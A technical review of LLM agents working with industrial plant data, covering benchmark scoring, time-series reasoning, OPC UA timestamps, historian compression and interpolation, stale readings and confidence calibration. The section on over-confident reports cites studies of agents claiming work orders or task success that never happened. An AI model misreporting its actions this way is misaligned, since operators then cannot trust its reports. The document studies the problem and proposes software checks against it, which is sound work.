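The headline gain from 65% to 82% compares scores from two different marking methods. With IBM's scoring instructions, GPT-4.1's task completion rose only from 65% to 70.8%, a gain that could be due to chance on a benchmark of this size. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also used GPT-4o as the judge, whereas IBM had used Llama 4 Maverick.

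The score for retrieving the right data fell from 0.77 to 0.51. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru attribute the whole fall to forecasting tasks, which scored zero because a graph query cannot run a forecast. Their explanation seems incomplete. If 35 tasks needed forecasting (23 forecasting tasks and 12 that combine several specialists) and scored zero, the other 104 would average about 0.68, still below 0.77. The more lenient scorer passed 21 of the 23 forecasting tasks when GPT-4o wrote the queries. Some of these tasks may not have required plant data, but the contrast with their zero retrieval score is another reason to distrust the 82%.

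The gain, whatever its size, could have two causes. The graph may organise the data better, or the model may do better because a database now does the counting and searching. To separate them, an experiment would need to vary the data format (flat records or a graph) separately from the model's task (reading the data or writing queries). Mandarapu and Kunkunuru changed both at once, along with the instructions to the model.

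They acknowledge that they did not test an ordinary relational database, which stores data in tables and can count events just as exactly. The agent could also run code on existing records. Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya report in *Deployed AI Agents for Industrial Asset Management* that IBM uses such an agent in large facilities to analyse events and work orders. The work-order specialist in AssetOpsBench already works this way, so the 65% baseline included some computation outside the model.

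The clearest evidence comes from changes to the instructions. With a basic prompt, the graph system passed only 55% of the 139 tasks, fewer than the document-based agent. Examples, a retry after errors and a better description of the data raised this to 83%. A graph and query writing don't help much if the model doesn't know the field names. On the failure-and-sensor tasks, correcting the property names in the data description raised the pass rate from 30% to 93%. The model had been writing "fm.properties" where the graph needed "fm.name".

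Even this evidence has limits. The three prompts were scored on the same 139 tasks, so the final one may fit those tasks better than new ones. Each result comes from a single run. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's company also makes the graph database.

For counting questions, the improvement probably comes mainly from moving the counting out of the model, since any database can count. Explicit links matter more for questions about how equipment is connected. A query can find what stops working when Chiller 6 fails only if someone has recorded which machines depend on it. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru had to add these dependencies because the benchmark's files did not contain them. In a plant, engineers would need to keep them up to date. If the link from P-101A to the compressor were missing, a query for affected equipment would return an incomplete list without warning.

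### Numbers, plots and analysis code

*Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) shows more directly what happens when code does the calculation instead of the model. Two open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions about trends, repeating patterns and anomalies in time series, which are measurements ordered by time. The models received the numbers as text, access to the data through Python code, or both.

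| Model and test | Guessing | Numbers | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, TimeSeriesExam | 40.1% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% |
| qwen3-next-80b, TimeSeriesExam | 40.1% | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, TSFU | 29.3% | 55.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% |

Code alone helped the stronger model and hurt the weaker one, but both did best when they had code and could also see the numbers. A limit on how much text the models could generate may explain part of the advantage of code alone over numbers alone. On TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b hit this limit in 26.8% of its answers with numbers alone and 4.2% with code alone.

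The best method also depended on the question. Reading the numbers worked better than code for finding outliers (74.0% compared with 64.8%) and abrupt changes (52.0% compared with 44.0%). Code was better for determining whether fluctuations grew or shrank, but its score of 27.5% was below the guessing rate for the test as a whole.

Code can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. A language-model judge found that about a quarter of the code-only answers used a suitable general approach but the wrong specific method. In one case, an agent tried to measure the period of a square wave by counting how often the signal changed sign. Halfway through, the signal stopped crossing zero but continued to vary, so the agent missed a change in the period. An agent could make the same mistake if it counted pump cycles by how often the flow crossed a fixed threshold. In another case, the code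 never ran successfully, and the agent assumed that two signals rose and fell together. An engineer who saw only the final answer could not tell that it was a guess.

Raw numbers are hard for language models to interpret, partly because of how the models process text. *Context information can be more important than reasoning for time series forecasting* (2025) points out that a model may split a long number into several pieces, which makes numerical patterns harder to recognise. The volume of data is also a problem, since one sensor with a reading every fifteen minutes produces 35,040 numbers a year.

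A plot makes the overall shape easier to see. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai et al., 2026) gave models the same heart recordings as plots and as text. GPT-4o answered 41.6% of questions correctly from plots and 40.1% from text, while Gemma 3 27B scored 49.7% and 42.1%. For GPT-4o, image resolution mattered more than the choice of format. Its accuracy was 31.0% with the coarsest images and 44.2% with the sharpest. In a plant, the plot's time span would also matter. A month of vibration data drawn 1,000 pixels wide puts 43 minutes into each pixel column, so a two-minute spike is at best a thin line.

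Exact values are also hard to read from plots. *LLaTiSA* (2026) adds a second image containing a table of positions and values, and reports that this leads to fewer invented numbers than supplying the series as text.

*TS-Skill* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten systems on 3,000 questions that required choosing a time scale, locating an event or combining several periods. Common questions about historian data require these skills. For example, finding a brief spike requires the right time scale, and finding the day with the highest flow requires comparing several periods.

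Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received numbers and a plot, answered 78% of the questions correctly, while an agent based on GPT-5.4 with analysis tools answered 72% correctly. Claude scored higher on locating events (0.87 out of 1, compared with 0.73). The agent scored higher on combining periods (0.79, compared with 0.72), but when the task also required choosing the time scale, it scored 0.49 and Claude scored 0.63.

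The underlying models differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using plots or tools. GPT-5.4 also wrote the questions, which may have helped the agent. All the data are synthetic and may lack the noise and gaps of real measurements. The more useful finding is that an agent with a tool for computing averages must still choose the right period and time scale.

These results suggest that software should do the calculations on plant data, and that the model should also get the relevant readings or a plot, so that it might detect something the calculations miss. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

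### Reducing the errors

The evidence is strongest for clear tag descriptions, because of the jump from 30% to 93% after Mandarapu and Kunkunuru corrected the property names. That result concerns database fields, but the same principle applies to tags. A tag list for P-101A could give each tag's plain name, equipment, position on the pump, unit, normal range and whether it records a momentary value or a running total. This would help the agent distinguish inlet from outlet pressure, but it would not tell the agent which pump an operator means by "P-101".

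When "P-101" could mean pump A or pump B, the agent should ask the operator, because only the operator can settle which was meant. Patel and colleagues found failures to ask for clarification in around 10% of cases, so they let the specialist agents put questions to the coordinating agent. Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%, a gain small enough to be partly chance. The coordinating agent is also a model, and it has no information about the operator's intention beyond what the question contains.

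Tools should return the unit with every value. In the system that Rayfield and colleagues describe, units are part of the sensor's descriptive data, separate from the readings. An agent that receives only "6.0" may guess the unit, and is less likely to make a mistake if it receives "6.0 bar". Software should also do any conversion, using the unit on record. If that record is wrong, for example because someone replaced a sensor without updating its entry, every answer will repeat the error, and the stated unit will make it look credible.

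Computed summaries reduce the amount of data the model must read. For an hour of vibration data, a tool could return the minimum, maximum, average, number of readings and time of the maximum. The two-minute spike on P-101A would appear as "maximum 12 mm/s at 14:07" even if the agent had asked for an average. Fixed summaries also avoid some coding errors. In AssetOpsBench, predefined tools ran successfully more often than code the agents wrote. But a summary covers only what its designers expected. A slow rise and a slow fall can have the same minimum, maximum and average, so the agent still needs access to the readings.

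Each answer should cite its tag, time range, unit and aggregation. An answer could read: "Maximum bearing vibration on P-101B was 2.1 mm/s, 1 to 7 June, local time, from one-minute readings." An operator who asked about P-101A can then see the mistake at once. The software should copy these details from the query it executed, because a model could cite the intended tag instead of the one it read. It is unknown how many errors operators would catch this way. The citation doesn't show whether the sensor was working or whether the agent drew the right conclusion, but it lets the operator repeat the query.

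## Stale, missing and poor-quality readings

An agent can query the right tag in the right unit and still report a number that is no longer correct. The connection may have dropped, the sensor may have failed, or the process may have changed since the reading was taken. A reading is stale when it is too old for the decision that depends on it. A value from ten minutes ago can be recent enough for a monthly report but too old for deciding whether to close a valve.

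### How readings age on the way to the model

Suppose pump P-101 draws water from a tank with a level sensor. The PLC reads the sensor many times a second. SCADA software polls the PLC, meaning it requests the value at fixed intervals. If the interval is five seconds, the level on the operator's screen can be five seconds old.

Historians often receive data less regularly. AVEVA's *Exception reporting*, a page on the company's PI historian, describes a report-on-change rule in which the program collecting the data ignores any value inside a deadband, a small range around the last value it reported. AVEVA's *ExcDev, ExcDevPercent, ExcMax, and ExcMin* gives a typical deadband as 1% of the tag's full range, so the tank level could drift by almost a percentage point without a new report. Engineers can also set a maximum time between reports, such as 600 seconds, after which the program sends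 the level even if it hasn't changed.

Network failures add longer delays. Plant software commonly stores readings during an outage and forwards them once the connection returns. Until then, the historian's newest value dates from before the failure. The late readings then fill the gap, so a question about 13:30 can get a different answer at 14:30 than it did at 13:45.

An office copy of the plant data adds the time since its last update to the age of a reading. A cache, which keeps recent results so that software doesn't have to fetch them again, adds further delay.

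The last delay comes from the agent's conversation history. Once the agent has read the tank level, the reading stays in the text the model receives on every later run. If the operator asks after lunch whether the tank has room for another delivery, the model can answer from the morning's reading without making a tool call, even if all the plant equipment is working perfectly.

### What OPC UA sends with each number

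An OPC UA reading includes information about its age and quality. OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue*, part of the published standard, defines four main fields.

| Field | Meaning | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The measurement | 78.0 |
| Status code | The quality code: Good, Uncertain or Bad, with an optional reason | Good |
| Source timestamp | Time set by the data source, which should mark the last change of the value or status | 14:00:00 |
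| Server timestamp | Time when the server received the value or last knew it to be accurate | 14:03:00 |

The source and server timestamps can differ without any fault. In the standard's example, a device checks a value every half second and last sent an update three minutes ago. Because the connection is good, the server treats the lack of updates as no change in the value and moves the server timestamp forward every half second. Software that measured age by the source timestamp would reject this reading, although it is current. The server timestamp is the better measure of age here, but it would also keep advancing if the sensor had frozen.

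If a reading passes through several servers, each one adds its own server timestamp but must leave the source timestamp unchanged. A reading's calculated age also depends on the clocks. If the clock that sets the timestamp is 10 minutes fast, a 12-minute-old reading appears to be 2 minutes old.

The standard requires client software to check at least whether a value's status is Good, Uncertain or Bad before using it. An adapter that returns only the number makes this check impossible. For a Bad reading, the server replaces the value with a null, so the model receives no number. An Uncertain reading can still contain a number, and without the status code the model can't distinguish it from a Good reading. A Good status can also be uninformative, because a server that doesn't support status information has to report every value as Good.

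Developers often pass data to models as JSON. OPC UA's JSON encoding leaves out a reading's status when it is Good, as the OPC Foundation's *5.4.2.18 DataValue* specifies. A missing status can therefore mean either that the reading is good or that the adapter dropped the field. An adapter built for a language model should always write out "Good".

A successful tool call also doesn't guarantee a usable reading. In the *IndustriConnect* adapters, every reply has a success flag and a field for details such as how long the call took and how many attempts it needed. These describe the call rather than the reading, so a call can succeed in three milliseconds and return a level measured an hour ago.

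### Unchanged values and compressed histories

If a tank level reading has stayed at 78% for six hours, the tank may be idle, the connection may be down, or the sensor may be stuck. *Tureis* (2026), a study of smart-home sensors, distinguishes the last two cases by separating faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it sending wrong data. The second group includes sensors that repeat one value or drift slowly away from the true one.

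A ten-minute maximum silence helps identify a lost connection, because the regular reports stop. It doesn't reveal a stuck sensor, which keeps reporting 78%. A working level sensor's reading usually flickers slightly as the water moves, but the collecting program's deadband discards changes that small, so the record of a working sensor can look as flat as that of a stuck one.

Many historians then thin the data again. AVEVA's *Compression testing* explains swinging-door compression, in which the software tracks the last stored value and the newest value, called the snapshot. It calculates two lines from the stored value, one passing slightly above the snapshot and one slightly below. If the next reading falls between the lines, the software discards the old snapshot, makes the new reading the snapshot and narrows the angle between the lines. If the reading falls outside the lines, the software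 stores the old snapshot and starts again from there, so it keeps only the end points of a straight stretch of data.

An archive may keep only a small fraction of a tag's readings. In *Exception Compression and their Impacts On PI System Performance*, Bregenzer (2023) gives the example of an on/off status tag that the system read once a second for 48 hours. The archive kept 15 of the 172,800 readings. An agent that expected one reading a second would conclude that 99.99% of the data were missing.

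Compression also distorts simple averages. In the earlier example of a two-minute vibration spike, the historian might store 3 mm/s at 14:00 and 14:06, 12 at 14:07 and 14:08, and 3 at 14:09 and 15:00. The plain average of these six values is 6.0 mm/s, far above the true average of 3.3, because 51 of the 60 minutes lie between the last two points. An agent that writes its own analysis code has to weight each value by the time it covers.

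### Queries across an outage

When an agent queries a historian for one value every ten minutes, the historian may have stored nothing at some of those times. The historian can return the last known value, or it can interpolate, which means estimating a value from the stored ones on either side. GE's *Interpolated Sampling Mode* explains that compression makes interpolation necessary. The evenly spaced numbers an agent receives are therefore often estimates.

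For linear interpolation, AVEVA gives the formula

Vc = V1 + (V2 − V1) × (Tc − T1) / (T2 − T1)

where V1 and V2 are the stored values before and after the requested time Tc, and T1 and T2 are their times. The result lies on a straight line between the two values.

Suppose the flow from pump P-101 was 120 m³ per hour at 13:00, and the connection failed a minute later. The pump tripped at 13:10 and restarted at 13:50. When the connection returned at 14:00, the flow was 116 m³ per hour. An agent that later requests the flow for 13:30 gets an interpolated value of 120 + (116 − 120) × 30/60 = 118 m³ per hour, although the pump was stopped at that time.

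| Type of query | Answer without a record of the outage | Answer if the system recorded the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Last known value at 13:30 | 120 | 120 with a stale flag, or no value |
| Interpolated value at 13:30 | 118 | No value |
| Recorded values, 13:00 to 14:00 | 120 at 13:00 and 116 at 14:00 | The same two values, with a null at 13:01 |
| True flow at 13:30 | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column depends on the product and its settings. In an example from AVEVA, a broken connection leaves a null in the archive, and a query for a time inside the gap returns that null. According to AVEVA's *HistorianInterpolationType Enumeration*, if either neighbouring value is null, the historian returns the last value stored before the requested time. If nothing wrote a null, perhaps because the collecting program itself had stopped, the archive contains no sign of an outage, and the historian interpolates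 linearly between the values on either side of the gap.

OPC UA partly addresses this problem by using status codes to mark doubtful values. In the OPC Foundation's *5.4.3.2.3 Stepped Interpolation and Interpolated Bounding Values*, an interpolated result next to a Bad reading creates a region with Uncertain status. If an adapter drops the status code, the agent can't distinguish this estimate from an ordinary reading.

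Interpolation can also mislead when every sensor works. GE's *StepValue Tag Property* describes a flow that jumps from 5 to 25 when someone opens a valve. If the historian has one reading from before the jump and another from an hour later, it will show a gradual rise through 15, a flow that never occurred. An agent looking for the cause might suspect a slow leak instead of an opened valve. Engineers can prevent this by marking the tag as one that changes in steps.

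Recorded values are the safest choice for investigating an outage, but an agent can still misread them. AVEVA's *Boundary Type (Core Services)* describes a setting that can make a query for 13:15 to 13:45 return the nearest values outside that period, 120 at 13:00 and 116 at 14:00. An agent that ignores their times would report two normal readings from the middle of the outage. An agent also can't tell how long a fault lasted by counting bad readings. When several arrive in a row, GE's historian collects only the first, according to GE's *Notes on Collector and Archive Compression*, so a six-hour fault can leave a single bad entry, just as a two-second fault can.

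### How old is too old

How long a reading stays usable depends on how quickly the process can move and how close it is to a limit. Let x be the reading and L the upper limit. Let r be the fastest plausible rate of change, a the age of the reading, and d the delay before someone acts on it. The reading is usable only if

r × (a + d) < L − x

Suppose the tank reads 78%, must stay below 90%, and is filling at 0.6 percentage points a minute. The reading is 12 minutes old when the agent answers, because the office copy was ten minutes old and the agent took two minutes to investigate. The operator concludes that the tank has room and closes the inlet valve ten minutes later. In those 22 minutes the level rises by 0.6 × 22 = 13.2 points, to 91.2%, which is over the limit.

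The agent's answer was already wrong when it replied, because the level had reached 85.2%. The reading was usable for 20 minutes in total (12 ÷ 0.6). With a ten-minute delay before action, it had to be less than ten minutes old when it arrived.

The rate must be the fastest plausible one, which may be much higher than the current rate. If a second inlet pump could start and fill the tank at 1.5 points a minute, the reading would stay usable for only eight minutes. Measurement error also shortens the time. With a deadband of one point, the true level could already be almost 79%, leaving 11 points, or about 18 minutes. The delay includes the time the valve takes to close.

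General-purpose limits are too loose for this tank. The PI tool described in AVEVA's *Find and view stale and bad points* treats a tag as stale after four hours by default. At 0.6 percentage points a minute, an empty tank would overflow in under three hours. A four-hour limit could be reasonable for a slow trend such as early bearing wear, if the rate used to set it allows for how quickly a damaged bearing can get worse.

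The rule doesn't work for a quantity that can jump. A pump can stop or a valve can switch at any moment, so a rate of change can't bound the error in an old on/off status. The agent needs a fresh reading of such a tag whenever an action depends on it.

### Whether agents notice

Showing agents the timestamps might be enough if they tracked the age of readings on their own. Since 2025, researchers have tested agents' awareness of time in several ways, but none of the tests described below used plant data.

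*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which a tool had returned information and the user later asked about it again. Each of the 1,864 conversations had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from the earlier result, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement.

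The score averages how often the model called a tool when people wanted a fresh call and how often it answered directly when they didn't. Guessing would score 50%. The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and no model exceeded 65% with a timestamp on every message. Timestamps led most models to call tools more often in both kinds of case, even when the information could hardly have changed.

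The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they judged age partly by the number of messages. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces contained a timestamp. The scores hardly improved even when the researchers supplied the elapsed time, so that the models didn't have to calculate it.

This score has a drawback for a plant because it penalizes needless and missed calls equally. Rereading the tank level takes little effort, but failing to do so can cause an overflow. An agent that always made a fresh call would score 50% on this test and still be the safer one to use.

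The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in simulated office software. After the agent saw a value, such as the location of a clinic session, the software changed it without notice. The agent could check the page with the correct value at any time. Before the final step, the researchers gave the agent either no extra information, a reminder with a link to that page, or the current value.

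| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance claim, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance claim, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance claim, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 failed every booking without help but handled every insurance claim. The task wording may explain part of this difference, because the insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic instructions gave no similar hint. An operator who types "set the flow to match the current tank level" may therefore get better results than one who leaves out "current". The samples are small, and each model attempted each case once per condition. Of these comparisons, only the clinic result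 for showing the value instead of a reminder remained significant after Kadu and colleagues corrected for all their tests.

An agent can repeat an old value from the conversation even after it has been told of a change. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested how well a small model, Qwen3-8B, could report the state of files that switched between two states. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model without written reasoning scored 0.99 when the last written value was still correct, but 0.28 when later switches had made that value outdated. The below-chance score means the model tended to repeat the old value.

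*StaleBench* (2026) found a similar effect in agents' long-term memory. It compared two memory systems that ranked the same entry first for every question. The accuracy of the model reading the results still differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another when the entries had no dates. Retrieving the newest fact is not enough if the system also returns older versions.

There is less evidence on failed sensors. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) injects noisy, stuck, drifting and missing readings, but tests forecasting models, not agents. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) uses real plant data. Its agents help analysts in the process industry sort alarms. Typically, fewer than 20% of these alarms are informative, partly because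 cable and sensor faults set them off. The preliminary results, which one experienced analyst helped to evaluate, were encouraging. The work concerns machine faults and alarms, and does not test whether an agent notices an old timestamp.

Models may also give readings too little weight. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) found that numerical readings had almost no influence on models' decisions when a user's statement contradicted a sensor that was always right. If this carries over to plants, an operator's remark that a tank is half empty could outweigh a fresh reading of 85%.

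### Checks that software can make

These results favour building checks into the tools over giving the model instructions. Cheng and colleagues found that a general reminder about elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. In the clinic test, giving the model a reminder was also far less effective than giving it the current value.

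A tool can enforce an age limit by refusing to return a reading that is too old. GE's historian already has a query option that returns an error instead of data for stale tags. GE's example sets the limit at seven days, which suits a search for abandoned tags. For an agent, engineers would have to use the age rule to set a limit for each tag, which means estimating how fast each quantity can change.

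The delay before action is harder to know in advance. The agent is a poor judge of it. *AgentTime* (2026) cites research in which models made substantial errors predicting their own running time. The software could instead put an expiry time on the answer, such as "78% at 14:00, not valid after 14:20", so that an operator who reads it at 14:25 knows to ask again.

Refusals create a risk because agents often handle errors badly, as they did in AssetOpsBench. An agent that receives "reading too old" might fall back on an earlier number in its conversation. Software can prevent this by deleting a tag's previous value whenever a new value or a refusal arrives. *StaleBench* found that removing old entries works when the system can recognise that two entries describe the same fact and the entries arrive in order. In a plant, exact tag names make matching entries easy, but buffered readings can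 arrive out of order, so the software should sort them by source timestamp.

Rejecting readings with Bad quality codes is simple, and clients are already expected to do it under the OPC UA standard. Uncertain readings need a policy. For example, a tool could show them to an operator with a warning but block commands based on them. These checks don't catch a stuck or drifting sensor whose status is still Good.

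A second measurement can reveal such a sensor. If the tank holds 100 m³, a rise of 0.6 points a minute means 36 m³ more flows in than out each hour. If the flow meters show that difference while the level reading stays at 78%, at least one instrument is wrong. The comparison doesn't identify which one, so the agent should report the conflict and leave the diagnosis to a technician. The comparison also fails if the sensors share a fault, such as a broken network link that freezes all their readings at once.

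A control loop can hide a fault in its own sensor. If the flow meter on P-101 reads 10 m³ per hour too high, the PLC slows the pump until the meter shows the setpoint of 120, so the tag looks normal while the true flow is 110. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites research in which control loops hid sensor faults in heating and cooling systems. A second measurement to check the meter therefore has to come from outside the loop, for example from the temperature of the compressor that the water cools.

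Before sending a command, software should reread the relevant tags directly from the controller, not from a cache. The tool that sends the command can do this, and refuse to send it if the value has moved too far from the one the agent relied on. Rereading removes most of the delay between reading and command, including any time the command spent waiting for a person's approval. This check is separate from readback, which confirms afterwards that the command took effect.

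Re-reading the level before sending a command prevents the agent from acting on old data, but it doesn't help if the command comes too late. In the tank example, a fresh reading just before the valve closed would have shown 91.2%, already over the limit. A tank that keeps filling while people and agents deliberate needs an interlock that shuts the inlet before the level reaches 90%.

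## Over-confident diagnoses and reports

An agent with a fresh reading from the right sensor can still draw the wrong conclusion from it or misreport what it has done. Suppose it finds a bearing vibration of 7.4 mm/s on pump P-101 and replies, "The bearing is worn. Confidence: 95%. I have created a work order." The diagnosis may be wrong, the stated confidence may be too high, and the work order may not exist.

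An LLM agent may give a diagnosis that goes beyond the evidence, such as attributing a pump's high vibration to worn bearings. Vibration also rises when the pump and motor shafts are misaligned, or when low suction pressure makes vapour bubbles form and collapse in the water (cavitation), and the overall vibration level doesn't distinguish between these causes. A language model produces likely text, and manuals often mention worn bearings together with high vibration, so the agent can name the usual cause without ruling out the others.

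An agent's confidence figure may not match its accuracy. The model generates "95%" as text, usually without calculating it from past results. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, cite research in which training on human feedback made such figures less reliable and more overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents are also overconfident because they tend to justify actions they have already committed to.

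An agent may report creating a work order that does not exist. *MCAIR* (2026) defines this error as a mismatch between the final report and the recorded actions, and does not treat it as evidence of intended deception. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in physical surroundings, some agents reported success without making any progress. They may have misjudged the state of the task, or reporting success may have been their default way to stop. The test could not distinguish between these two explanations.

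### Calibration

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. Of the diagnoses it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Formally, Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p for every value p the agent uses. One diagnosis can't show whether an agent is calibrated, because a diagnosis made with 80% confidence can turn out right or wrong even if the agent is calibrated.

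Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy over many diagnoses. It groups the diagnoses by stated confidence, calculates the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The table shows 100 diagnoses by an imaginary agent.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points | 1.0 |
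| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points | 6.0 |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 points | 12.5 |
| All | 100 | 64 | 64% | | ECE = 19.5 points |

Researchers usually write this result as 0.195. However, a low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make the agent's confidence figures useful. If the agent attached "64%" to every diagnosis and 64% of them were correct, its ECE would be zero, but an engineer could not tell which diagnoses to check first.

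The Brier score also takes this into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The agent in the table scores 0.270, worse than the 0.230 it would get by always stating 64%. If software replaced the agent's three stated probabilities with the measured accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the score would improve to 0.227. This is barely better than always stating 64%, because the agent is only slightly more accurate when it states a higher probability.

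Calibrated confidence in each step of a task does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps succeed on the same runs, and never if they succeed on opposite runs. For ten steps with a 90% success rate each, multiplication gives 35%. The true figure could be anywhere from 0%, if the steps all fail on different runs, to 90%, if they all fail on the same ones. This assumes that the agent can't repair a failed step, so retries could raise the figure.

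### Confidence in tests of agents

The clearest measurements come from programming, where tests can determine whether the work was correct. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 software repairs. The same models then reviewed the proposed repairs and estimated the chance that each was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
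|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also barely separated correct repairs from incorrect ones. The reviews had an AUROC, the chance that a correct repair gets a higher estimate than an incorrect one, of between 0.51 and 0.58, where guessing would give 0.5. Estimates made before any work began did slightly better for all three models, although the differences could be due to chance. Repairs that looked plausible may have raised the reviewers' estimates, much as a fluent diagnosis of P-101 might reassure an engineer.

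Asking several models is not a reliable safeguard either. Before the repairs started, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

The type of tool also affects confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared search tools with code execution, using the small model Qwen2.5-3B. On one set of factual questions, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 88% without tools and 95% after training to use search. On a set of mathematics problems, it was 97% without tools and 89% after training to run code, which is still far too high for wrong answers. Code returns an error or a definite result, whereas a search nearly always finds something that looks relevant. An agent that searches old work orders for P-101 may therefore become more confident in a wrong cause.

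### Why most warnings can be false

Diagnoses also depend on how common faults are, known as the base rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 routine pump checks and 1% of the pumps have a fault. It detects 90% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of the healthy pumps.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

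Only 9 of about 58.5 warnings, or 15%, are correct. The agent is still right in 95% of all checks, because most pumps are healthy and it usually gives no warning for them. If it reports 95% confidence in each warning, it overstates the chance of a fault by a factor of six. A program that never gave a warning would be right in 99% of the checks but would find no faults.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than detecting the last few faults. If the false alarm rate on healthy pumps fell from 5% to 1%, 48% of the warnings would be right. If the system instead detected every fault but the false alarm rate stayed at 5%, only 17% of the warnings would be right.

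If a second check with the same error rates also found a fault, the probability of a real fault would rise from 15% to 77%, but only if the two checks' errors were independent. An oil sample might be nearly independent. A second model that reads the same vibration data would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. The base rate also depends on why operators run the check. If they ask only about pumps that already sound wrong, and 30% of those have a fault, 89% of the agent's warnings will be right.

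A 15% chance of a fault can still justify action. If C is the cost of acting when there is no fault and M is the loss from ignoring a real one, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds C / (C + M). If a missed fault costs €20,000, a €200 inspection is worthwhile above about 1%, and dismantling the pump for €10,000 only above 33%. The true 15% therefore justifies only the inspection, but a planner who believed a stated 95% might have the pump dismantled.

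### Matching sensors to failures

An agent also needs to know which sensors can reveal which failures. *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel et al., 2025) tests this knowledge with 8,296 multiple-choice questions about ten types of equipment, including pumps, compressors and electric motors. One question asks which sensor is most relevant to a fault in a motor's rotor windings, with options such as oil debris, voltage and current. The answers come from ISO documents that mark the useful sensors for each failure, and from experts.

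OpenAI's o1 scored highest on the 2,667 questions with a single correct answer, with 60.4%. It scored 58.6% on pumps, 43.6% on electric motors and 70.9% on generators. When the options were reordered and relabeled from A, B, C to P, Q, R, and another model reworded the questions without changing the correct answers, o1's accuracy fell to 44.2% and Llama 4 Scout's fell from 54.0% to 24.1%.

Part of o1's decline came from choosing too many options. The instructions did not specify that only one was correct, and o1 added wrong options to its answer more than twice as often after the changes. The exact size of the decline is uncertain, because o1's loss is 0.11 instead of 0.16 on the study's separate stability measure. On that measure, o3-mini and GPT-4.1 hardly changed when the researchers altered only the format, but o3-mini lost 0.05 and GPT-4.1 lost 0.08 when the wording changed too.

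On questions with ten options, o1 scored 5.74%, below the 10% expected from picking one at random. This is probably a poor measure of its engineering knowledge. The model selected 3.7 options per question on average, and three other OpenAI models each scored 5.62%, which suggests a problem with the test or its scoring.

Three reliability engineers averaged 60.2% on a sample of 80 questions, where they could also answer "don't know". They agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.46), so some of the models' errors may be on questions whose answers engineers would dispute.

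In July 2026, *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* examined whether training on such questions helps. It used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,133 questions for training and 534 for testing. It also tested a search method that uses no language model and scores each option by its similarity to correct and incorrect options in the training questions.

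| Method | Original questions | Changed options | Changed options and wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without training | 55.4% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 88.0% | 43.1% | 40.8% |
| Search without a language model | 73.4% | 29.2% | 27.0% |

Training clearly improved the score, but the trained model lost more than half its accuracy when the questions changed. Rewording accounted for only about two points of that loss. The untrained model fell below the roughly 27% that blind guessing would score on the original questions.

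Shuffling alone can't explain these results. The search method scores each option separately by its content, so reordering or relettering the options should not affect its choice, yet it lost 44 points. The study also mentions added wrong options, which could account for much of the decline, but it gives no separate score for them, so the cause remains unclear. The safest conclusion is that a score of 88% on familiar questions does not predict performance on altered ones.

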